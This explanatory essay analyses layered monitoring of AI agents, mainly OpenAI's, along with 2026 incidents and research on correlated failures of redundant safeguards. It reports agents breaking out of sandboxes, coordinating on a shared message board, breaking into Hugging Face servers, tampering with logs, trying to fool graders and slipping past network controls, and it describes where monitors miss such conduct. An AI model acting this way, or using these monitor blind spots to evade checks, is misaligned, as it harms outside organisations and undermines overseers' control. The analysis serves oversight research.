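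Layer 1 is an AI model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Reinforcement learning runs on frontier models skip the probes and go directly to this reviewer, as does internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer therefore has to read all of this traffic. NDTV Profit attributes the arrangement to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they miss too much on this work or that they raise too many alarms.

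For those two kinds of work, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window (the text it can process at once). OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A time limit matters because an agent can do a lot within one long turn.

Layer 2 is an investigating agent. It can read the available records from the monitored agent's earlier context windows, reconstruct what happened and run code in an isolated environment. It can also check the purpose of an evaluation, which should help it clear harmless cases, such as an agent attacking a test server because the test requires it. OpenAI runs separate investigators for security, where somebody may need to intervene, and for alignment, where the behaviour may be worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

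Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs. It compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and reports of past incidents. For example, an agent may write that it is only running local tests while the network log shows a connection to an outside server. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. For work that does not go through Layer 3, the Layer 2 investigator can alert a person directly.

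High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article about the system, reports that false alarms prevent the company from paging people around the clock for all its work. Staff can be paged at any hour only about frontier training. Alerts about other traffic are limited to working hours, and paging is off for internal traffic from Codex, a coding agent. The system's four automated stages evidently still let through too many false alarms for staff to be on call for everything.

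An automatic pause could cover that gap. Some critical alerts can already pause the affected work while the investigation continues. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a run would stop if staff could not clear a flag within 30 minutes. At the end of October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within that time. False alarms are a problem here too, because each one interrupts legitimate work.

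A similar system monitors some customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. In those cases, the last step of the chain depends on whether the customer has anyone ready to respond.

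When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample in training and leaves the reward unchanged, to avoid teaching its models to keep misconduct out of their written reasoning. Monitoring runs separately from training, which means training does not wait for each investigation to finish, but an agent can act before anyone has checked what it is doing.

Diario TI notes that OpenAI gave no detection rates, so outsiders cannot make a table like the one above for the real system. OpenAI did report that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two other versions, Terra and Luna, partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. It also replayed the records of July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox.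 That is encouraging, but one replay of a known incident is weak evidence of recall on new ones.

### The random 5% sample

OpenAI sends the Layer 1 reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. Diario TI explains that the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

The sample does little to catch individual cases. In the worked example, the cheap monitor misses five harmful sessions and leaves about 950,000 sessions unflagged. A 5% sample of the unflagged sessions would contain about 47,500, including an average of 0.25 harmful ones. It would also nearly double the reviewer's workload.

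The sample is more useful for discovering a blind spot. Suppose the agents start misbehaving in a new way that the monitor never flags, and this happens in another 100 of the million sessions. The sample would contain about five of them. If the reviewer recognises 90% of such cases, the chance that it flags at least one is about 99%. Each case it finds represents about 20 unflagged sessions of the same kind, so the company can estimate how many the monitor is missing. If the monitor missed only five sessions, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 21%, and the company would need to sample for much longer.

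This method can reveal only misbehaviour that the later stages recognise. If the reviewer also treats the new behaviour as harmless, the sample will appear clean. OpenAI lists other checks: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or AI systems try to defeat the monitors. In a simulated attack, the tester knows which sessions are harmful and can count the misses directly, but the result applies only to attacks that somebody thought to simulate.

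### What the monitoring costs

In August 2026 OpenAI said its expanded monitoring used compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", The Next Web reported. Inference means running a model rather than training it. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* stresses that the figure is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips or budget, and that the compute needed for monitoring varies greatly with the kind of work. The worked example suggests that this may be partly because work that skips the low-compute first stage takes much more compute to monitor.

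If a developer with a fixed supply of chips monitored everything at that rate, it could run about 17% less. OpenAI has not said what share of its computing it monitors, so the total amount of computing it uses for monitoring is unknown. The share has probably grown, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends monitoring of frontier models to all internal deployments that use tools. The August estimate predates the October description of the system, and the rate may have changed since.

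### The March 2026 monitoring of coding agents

Before building the larger system, OpenAI used a simpler one on its internal coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor built with the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It read each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of completion and assigned a category and severity level. People then reviewed the suspicious cases. Because the monitor worked only on finished sessions, it could help prevent harm from recurring but could not stop it during a session.

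Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate properly. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, a model's sustained, hidden effort to pursue aims that its developers did not intend.

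The alerts also led to improvements. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting suspicious code into smaller steps so that none looked alarming, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the workarounds. It rewrote the instructions, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

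The alert counts cannot show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. Even if every alert were correct, 1,000 alerts could mean that the monitor caught all of 1,000 harmful sessions or a tenth of 10,000. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed cases in real traffic.

The absence of top-severity alerts is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an event does not occur in N independent trials, its true rate is below about 3 in N, with about 95% confidence. For 20 million sessions, that limit is about one in 6.7 million, but only if the monitor would have flagged every case. If it catches 1% of scheming sessions, the limit rises to about one in 67,000, or 300 sessions in the 20 million. Recall may well be lowest for scheming, because a scheming agent has a reason to conceal what it is doing.

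OpenAI offered some evidence on recall. The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and it found others that they had not. This check is useful because the reports came from an independent source, but its strength depends on how many there were. Even if the monitor caught all of 30 reported cases, it could still be missing up to about 10% of such cases. Employees also tend to report conduct they can see, so the check is weak evidence that the monitor catches well-hidden misbehaviour. The monitor also scored perfectly on a separate sabotage test, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several ways.

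Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups. Out of 20 million sessions, that could still be as many as 20,000, far more than the number that triggered alerts.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. One of its remedies is to have AI auditors provoke failures by changing the agent's task and environment and adapting to its responses. OpenAI can then see whether its safeguards detect and contain behaviour that would hardly ever occur in ordinary use.

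### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a cascade for a different purpose, to prevent users from obtaining dangerous information. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the protected model's activations. That model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments, produces those activations anyway as it answers, so the probe needs little extra computation. When the probe flags an exchange, the system sends it to a second stage, which adds a separate small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

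The second stage averages the probe's logit with the small model's, where a logit is the logarithm of the odds that an exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe puts the probability of harm at 70% and the small model puts it at 40%. Averaging their logits gives about 55%, so the probe's score still affects the result. In the three-stage example, by contrast, the reviewer's doubt alone would have decided the outcome.

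Averaging works best when the two classifiers make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the errors of a probe and an external classifier are more independent than those of two external classifiers. A plausible reason is that the probe uses the model's internal activity while the external classifier reads the text. Combining the two was also more robust and used less compute.

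An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), provides a baseline for cost and false refusals. It used separate classifier models, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 3,800 extra refusals, most of them presumably of harmless requests. A user who gets a mistaken refusal can rephrase the question, but if each mistake paged an engineer, the on-call team would soon stop responding to the alerts.

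## What happened in 2026 when some layers were missing?

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested real oversight chains. Between May and July, AI agents got around the limits on what they could reach, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but was not running them on the tests where this happened. On 20 September, the monitors were running and quickly reported another escape, but the agent continued for about two and a half hours.

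### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it ran the test in a sandbox but without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the most its models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on those 198, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

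OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they used a shared internal service as a message board, exchanged ways around the restrictions and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and copied some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

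OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date | What people or security tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the 5 July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
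| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected them to the break-in |

People or tools noticed something wrong three times before the break-in, first about six weeks ahead. On 27 June, nearly the whole chain of oversight was in place. An alert arrived, and responders correctly identified its source and could have asked for the run to stop. They may have taken the alert for a false alarm because they expected agents in a hacking test to look like attackers.

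OpenAI's later reforms suggest that the responders lacked clear rules on which kinds of behaviour require escalation and on who may pause a run or approve its return. The company is now writing these rules, and they list unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate. With that rule in place, staff on 27 June would have had reason enough to escalate because the message board existed, without having to decide whether it was dangerous.

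The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it dealt mainly with a software fault. OpenAI closed the known route to administrator control and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board later that day. The late-May team and the 27 June responders both had information that might have changed the decision to restart, but the leaders making that decision did not understand how significant the information was.

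OpenAI's two accounts of the incident differ on how much the early signals mattered. The technical report concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary published the same day, uses "should" instead. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, noted the difference. Using "should" amounts to admitting that staff had enough information to act, not just that the signals were there.

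The late-May warning also came while OpenAI was still training the research model. OpenAI later reviewed the model's reasoning from one of the runs used to train it, and found that unauthorised probing of infrastructure and the more serious kinds of forbidden communication between agents had both increased over the run. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour, which made it more likely to recur. A response in May might therefore have produced a better-behaved model. By July the model had already learned the behaviour, and a response could only interrupt it.

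Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI staff linked the break-in to the agents on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

Stopping everything then took more than a week. OpenAI halted the active tests soon after it began investigating the 19 July alert, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July they found another version still running with little traffic and shut it down. A stop mechanism depends on an accurate list of what is running. OpenAI has since started building tools to find and halt work across the company by agent, task or type of test.

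### Safeguards that OpenAI had but did not apply

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents' work. They did not cover these tests, so the coverage value for them in the chain formula was zero.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring where it thought the risk was highest, on work that combined capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. A test inside a sandbox would have seemed safer. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, OpenAI ran the models without their usual guardrails because it assumed they would stay in the sandbox. The article also cites Reuters reporting that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did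 not monitor by default.

Under this reasoning, containment and monitoring are substitutes, but that is true only while the sandbox holds. By late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent with internet access it should not have had. That observation should have led whoever decided where the monitors ran to place more value on monitoring the tests, but it could do so only if it reached them.

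OpenAI reports that its production classifiers, which screen customers' requests for dangerous hacking, would have flagged the agents' answers on ExploitGym as unsafe. But the test consists of writing attacks, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged honest attempts too, and turning them on would have blocked the test along with the misconduct.

A monitor that only observes does not have this problem, because it can alert staff without changing what the agent can do. OpenAI later used this approach in a related test of its Astra model, with the safeguards monitoring but not intervening. OpenAI could have done the same in July. The monitors already existed, so this would have required only computing time and somebody's attention.

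Instructions are another safeguard that OpenAI left out. Customers use its models with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could drop more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. For Codex, according to the technical report, the rate could drop to less than 1% of the baseline. The report describes the Codex experiments as preliminary, and "can drop" may refer to the best result rather than a typical one.

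Even a reliable 100-fold reduction would leave a problem when many agents are running. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar test with decoy targets, in which GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs. A 100-fold reduction would lower that to 0.56%, so about seven of 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board, would still try. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one agent tried would be over 99%. On a shared message board, one agent's success can also help all the others.

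These numbers come from different tests, so the figure of seven agents is only an illustration. Better instructions would still have helped a great deal, because seven agents make slower progress than hundreds and leave investigators much less to sort through. But the reduction applies to each agent, and the overall risk of an incident may fall by much less.

Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks actions that need special permission before they happen. It can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. A long attack gives the reviewer many chances to interrupt, but a persistent agent can try another route after each refusal. The result therefore depends partly on whether repeated refusals end the run.

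In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concludes from retrospective testing that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That is plausible for customers using the finished products, since several of the safeguards could have acted at different points. But the published experiments support only the weaker claim that the safeguards would have made the agents' misconduct rarer and easier to notice. OpenAI has not shown that all the safeguards together would have stopped a large group of agents that were sharing what they learned.

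### What the replay measured

OpenAI replayed the incident through its newer monitors, which produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, it had similarly estimated a warning of more than a day. Diario TI points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

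The main difficulty with the replay is hindsight. While investigating the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. It does not say how much of that work went into the monitors used in the later replay, but they probably included some of it, since the system was meant to prevent a repeat. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of unfamiliar escapes. After its developers have studied one escape closely, it may catch that one every time while still missing 40% of new ones, so a perfect replay would not show how well it catches new escapes.

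The replay mixes two questions that OpenAI could have separated. Running the June monitors, unchanged, on the July records would show what OpenAI lost by not applying the monitors it already had. Measuring how good its current monitors are requires incidents that the people improving them have not seen, so OpenAI could set aside some of the cases it discovers and use them only for testing.

It is also unclear when the "more than 30 hours" began. The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and 30 hours before that is about 22:30 on 9 July. That night, an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and then reached the internet. But OpenAI's own timeline has agents connecting to the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before the secrets leaked, which also fits "more than 30 hours". If the period began on the 9th, as the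 figure suggests, the replay doesn't show whether the monitors would have reported the earlier connections.

The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the program that graded them. This made the monitors' job easier than it would have been with a model that hid its plans.

Thirty hours should be enough for a prepared team to stop a run, but OpenAI had two weeks on 27 June. The replay measures detection, but the failure on 27 June came after detection, when people had to decide what the alert meant.

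### The outside investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders study what its agents had done. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), where they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note.

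Greenblatt's (2026) short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

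This adds to OpenAI's technical report, which presents the break-in mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. OpenAI's summary is closer to the investigators' account, explaining that most agents already had the right answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The scorer OpenAI was using did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the extra effort. A monitor looking only for stolen answers might have treated the incident as over within hours, before the most harmful part began.

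The attempts to tamper with logs matter for oversight because a monitor that reads an altered log may miss misbehavior. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is good news about the evidence available in July, but it doesn't show that the logs would withstand a more determined effort, since the agents were mostly trying to fool the graders and made little attempt to mislead human reviewers.

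The investigators examined the agents more closely than they examined the company. Redwood Research's version of the report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the late-May sighting. The public still relies largely on OpenAI to explain why staff did not act sooner, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people judge those decisions. Jackson and Ford found the limits of the investigation even more worrying than its findings. A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called the terms of access extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

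### The 20 September incident

By September OpenAI had extended its monitoring to kinds of work it had previously left out. The next escape came during a training exercise in which an agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using stored web pages without access to the live internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that when its searches failed, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot. The network controls blocked the direct request, but the agent found a gap in them. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France and then sent 18 requests for help with its task.

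Training had not prevented this, even though *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the reward signal already penalised the behaviour. A penalty makes an action less likely in future but cannot undo what the agent has already done.

The monitor did much better. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, an alert came about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. NDTV Profit adds that an automatic stop failed to trigger, so staff had to shut the run down by hand.

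A person knew about the alert for more than two hours while the agent could keep working, so neither slow detection nor an unread alert explains the delay. The reviewers may have been unsure whether the alert justified stopping an expensive run, or may have lacked the authority to decide. They may also have expected the automatic stop to work and had trouble stopping the run manually when it failed. OpenAI revised its response procedures afterwards, which suggests that the software was not the only problem.

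Under OpenAI's August rule, which already covered this situation, staff should pause an activity if they can't clear a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If the September alert had that priority and the 30 minutes began when it arrived, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot. The run continued for well over an hour and a half past that point.

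The wording of an automatic rule affects whether it stops the agent. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end tests if staff did not respond to a page. Such a timer would have done nothing on 20 September, because somebody responded within three minutes. In October, OpenAI was still developing a safeguard that would pause work unless somebody dismissed the alert, so work would also pause if a person had looked at the alert but not yet decided what to do.

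OpenAI said its safety case, the structured argument that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second held in this instance. Neither covered how soon a run would stop after detection.

The monitor's success had limits. When OpenAI looked for similar cases, it found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way, and the monitor had not given all of them the severity that OpenAI expected. An alert rated too low may not reach anyone in time. Some alerts were also misinterpreted. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, this was taken as a sign that it had not got out of the sandbox, even though its requests had.

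Nineteen messages to a chatbot probably did little damage. In July, however, the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face server process to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A delay of two and a half hours is about a fifth of that time, and with a more harmful agent it could have allowed serious damage.

OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent this kind of access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the company's improvements after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. With better containment, the slow stop would not have mattered on 20 September, but the next gap may be somewhere the new blocks do not cover.

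### How far two cases from one company go

In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. In September, the alert took 15 minutes. A likely reason is that the monitors covered more kinds of work by September, since they had not been running on the July tests. But the agents, tasks and methods of escape also differed, and the monitors had improved. Two incidents are too few to separate these causes.

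These cases show that a company can own a monitor and still have no monitoring where it needs it, and that people can start reviewing an alert within minutes and still take hours to stop the agent. One example of each is too few to estimate how often this happens. If a single late stop is treated as a random draw, it is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with procedures that work on time in up to 95% of cases.

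These incidents probably make response procedures look worse than they are, because outsiders may never hear about cases where a team stopped an agent promptly and nothing came of it. Undiscovered cases bias the record in the other direction, since failures that nobody has noticed aren't counted. Mediafax reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. It has notified dozens of other organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and it expects the review to take months.

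Other developers may have better response teams, or weaker monitors that report less. OpenAI's record doesn't show which, and its own chance of stopping an agent in time is still unknown. Estimating that chance would require OpenAI to publish its response times for all serious alerts, including those that ended without incident, and the results of unannounced drills.

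## Do more layers help if they fail together?

OpenAI responded to the September escape by adding two independent blocks instead of one. The value of a second block depends on how well it works when the first one fails, and it may do much worse in those cases than in general.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a company has two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions, and either layer can stop an action it detects. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same actions, 10% get past both, the same as with one layer.

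Most pairs fall somewhere in between. A correlation coefficient, written φ (phi), measures the overlap. It is 0 when one layer's misses are unrelated to the other's, and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same actions. For two layers that each miss a share p of harmful actions,

joint miss rate = p² + φp(1 − p)

The p² is the joint miss rate under independence, and the rest comes from correlated failure. With p at 10%, the formula gives:

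| φ | Both layers miss | Share of the independent layer's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column equals 1 − φ because adding the second layer lowers the miss rate by (1 − φ)p(1 − p). At φ = 0.5, the second layer still catches nearly half of the first layer's misses, so it may be well worth adding. But a company that multiplied the two miss rates and promised its customers a 1% miss rate would understate the actual rate by a factor of 5.5.

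If two layers' misses are positively correlated, multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both miss the same harmful action. At a fixed correlation, the true rate exceeds this estimate by a larger factor as the layers improve. For example, if each layer misses 1% of harmful actions, multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%. With a correlation of φ = 0.5, the true rate is about 0.5%, or fifty times as high.

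Layers' misses can be correlated even if their builders never meet, because some cases are hard for every layer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an analysis of AI systems that write, defend and test software, traces this explanation to a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose that nine in ten harmful actions are easy to detect and each layer misses 5% of them, while the rest are hard and each layer misses 55%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, two layers both miss 3.25% of harmful actions, which gives a correlation of φ = 0.25. More than nine in ten of these joint misses are hard cases.

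Adding layers reduces missed actions by less than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates, because the cases that are hard for one layer are also hard for the others. If ten layers each missed 10% of actions independently, all ten would miss the same action once in ten billion. With the mixture of easy and hard cases, ten layers would all miss about one action in 4,000.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

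Engineers often make hardware more reliable by adding spare copies. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this works because physical parts wear out independently. Software does not wear out, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. N-version programming tries to solve this by having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority answer.

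*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

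Each program was extremely reliable on its own, but Knight and Leveson found that several of them failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. Students on the same course may make more similar mistakes than engineers at different companies, so the experiment can't show how strong the correlation would be elsewhere.

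Supporters of N-version programming criticised the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work, which had examined only whether versions fail independently. Extra versions can still be useful when their failures are not independent, as the table above shows.

Proving that two highly reliable systems fail independently is also very hard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the low failure rates that life-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that two layers jointly miss fewer than one harmful action in a million, a company would have to test about three million harmful actions without a joint miss.

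### Programs written by different AI models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. It gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

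Many of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in programs written by agents from different companies and in all three languages.

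Majority voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, average failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the individual programs' failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419. Voting protected against an unusually bad program much better than against a shared mistake, because a majority that makes the same mistake wins the vote.

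If any one monitor can raise the alarm, a single monitor without the common blind spot is enough to catch what the others miss. A different kind of monitor is therefore more valuable in this system than in one that requires a majority vote.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, about 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs written by a single model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing a model's instructions barely changed how its failures overlapped with others.

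Yet the single-model groups were more reliable in absolute terms, at 94%, probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed an initial screening and so supplied more of these groups. A group of good programs with similar faults can be more reliable than a varied group that includes poor ones.

Models' mistakes may also be becoming more alike. Ghanem cites 2025 work by Goel and colleagues, which found that errors grow more correlated as models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Greater correlation doesn't necessarily mean more joint misses, because better models also miss less. Two monitors that each miss 10% with φ = 0.3 jointly miss 3.7%. If each improves to 5% while φ doubles to 0.6, they jointly miss about 3.1%, so the company is no worse off, but it loses most of the improvement it would have had if φ had stayed at 0.3.

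These results concern programs and AI judges. Ghanem treats the broader claim, that models fail together when they build, defend and test the same software, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

### Rules and AI judges

The most relevant measurements for overseeing agents come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026). Yang tested five gates, which decide whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead. One was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the other four were AI models acting as judges. Yang ran all five on the same 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that a gate should have blocked.

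One judge missed 59 of those 560 harmful actions. A second judge also missed 59, including 29 that the first had missed. Both judges therefore missed 5.2% of the harmful actions, nearly five times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 75, but only 7 of those were among the first judge's 59. The rules and the first judge therefore both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Adding the rules to the first judge was much more effective than adding the second judge, even though the rules missed more actions on their own.

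Other pairs followed the same pattern. The median φ was about 0.34 for two judges and almost exactly 0 for the rules and a judge. Choosing judges from different companies did little to make them more independent. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, its φ with the other judges was roughly 0.3 to 0.5, similar to the φ between judges from the same company.

A layer can score better on its own tests without improving the whole system. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's misses by about a fifth, but they caught no harmful action that any group of three judges had missed, so the system as a whole was no safer on these tests.

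The results also depend on what counts as a miss. One judge often sent actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Its miss rate is 1.4% if each referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it does not. In the chain model, the right figure depends on whether a reviewer is available and responds in time. Switching definitions reversed five of Yang's conclusions, but not the main contrast between rules and judges. With referrals counted as misses, the median φ for two judges rises to 0.43, while the median for rules paired with judges stays near 0.

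Yang detected no correlation between rules and judges, but the data were too few to rule out a substantial one for some pairs, so the study did not establish that they are independent. The rules' developers had also adjusted them using two of the three collections of actions. On the third, which covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud accounts, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions. Every gate missed most of the risky commands collected by another team, and pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between independence and complete overlap on those commands. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the gates, so the joint miss rates do not apply to a determined adversary.

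### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Training methods can fail together too, but researchers cannot yet count joint failures on the highly capable systems they worry about most. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai instead consider which of seven conditions might make each of seven techniques fail. They find that feedback from people, feedback from AI models, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor share five of these conditions. All three techniques fit into the way companies already train models, which makes them easy to combine but also exposes them to many of the same problems.

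Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them. The paper marks the two techniques as follows:

| Condition | Could debate fail? | Could representation engineering fail? |
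|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Unclear | No |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | No |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes |

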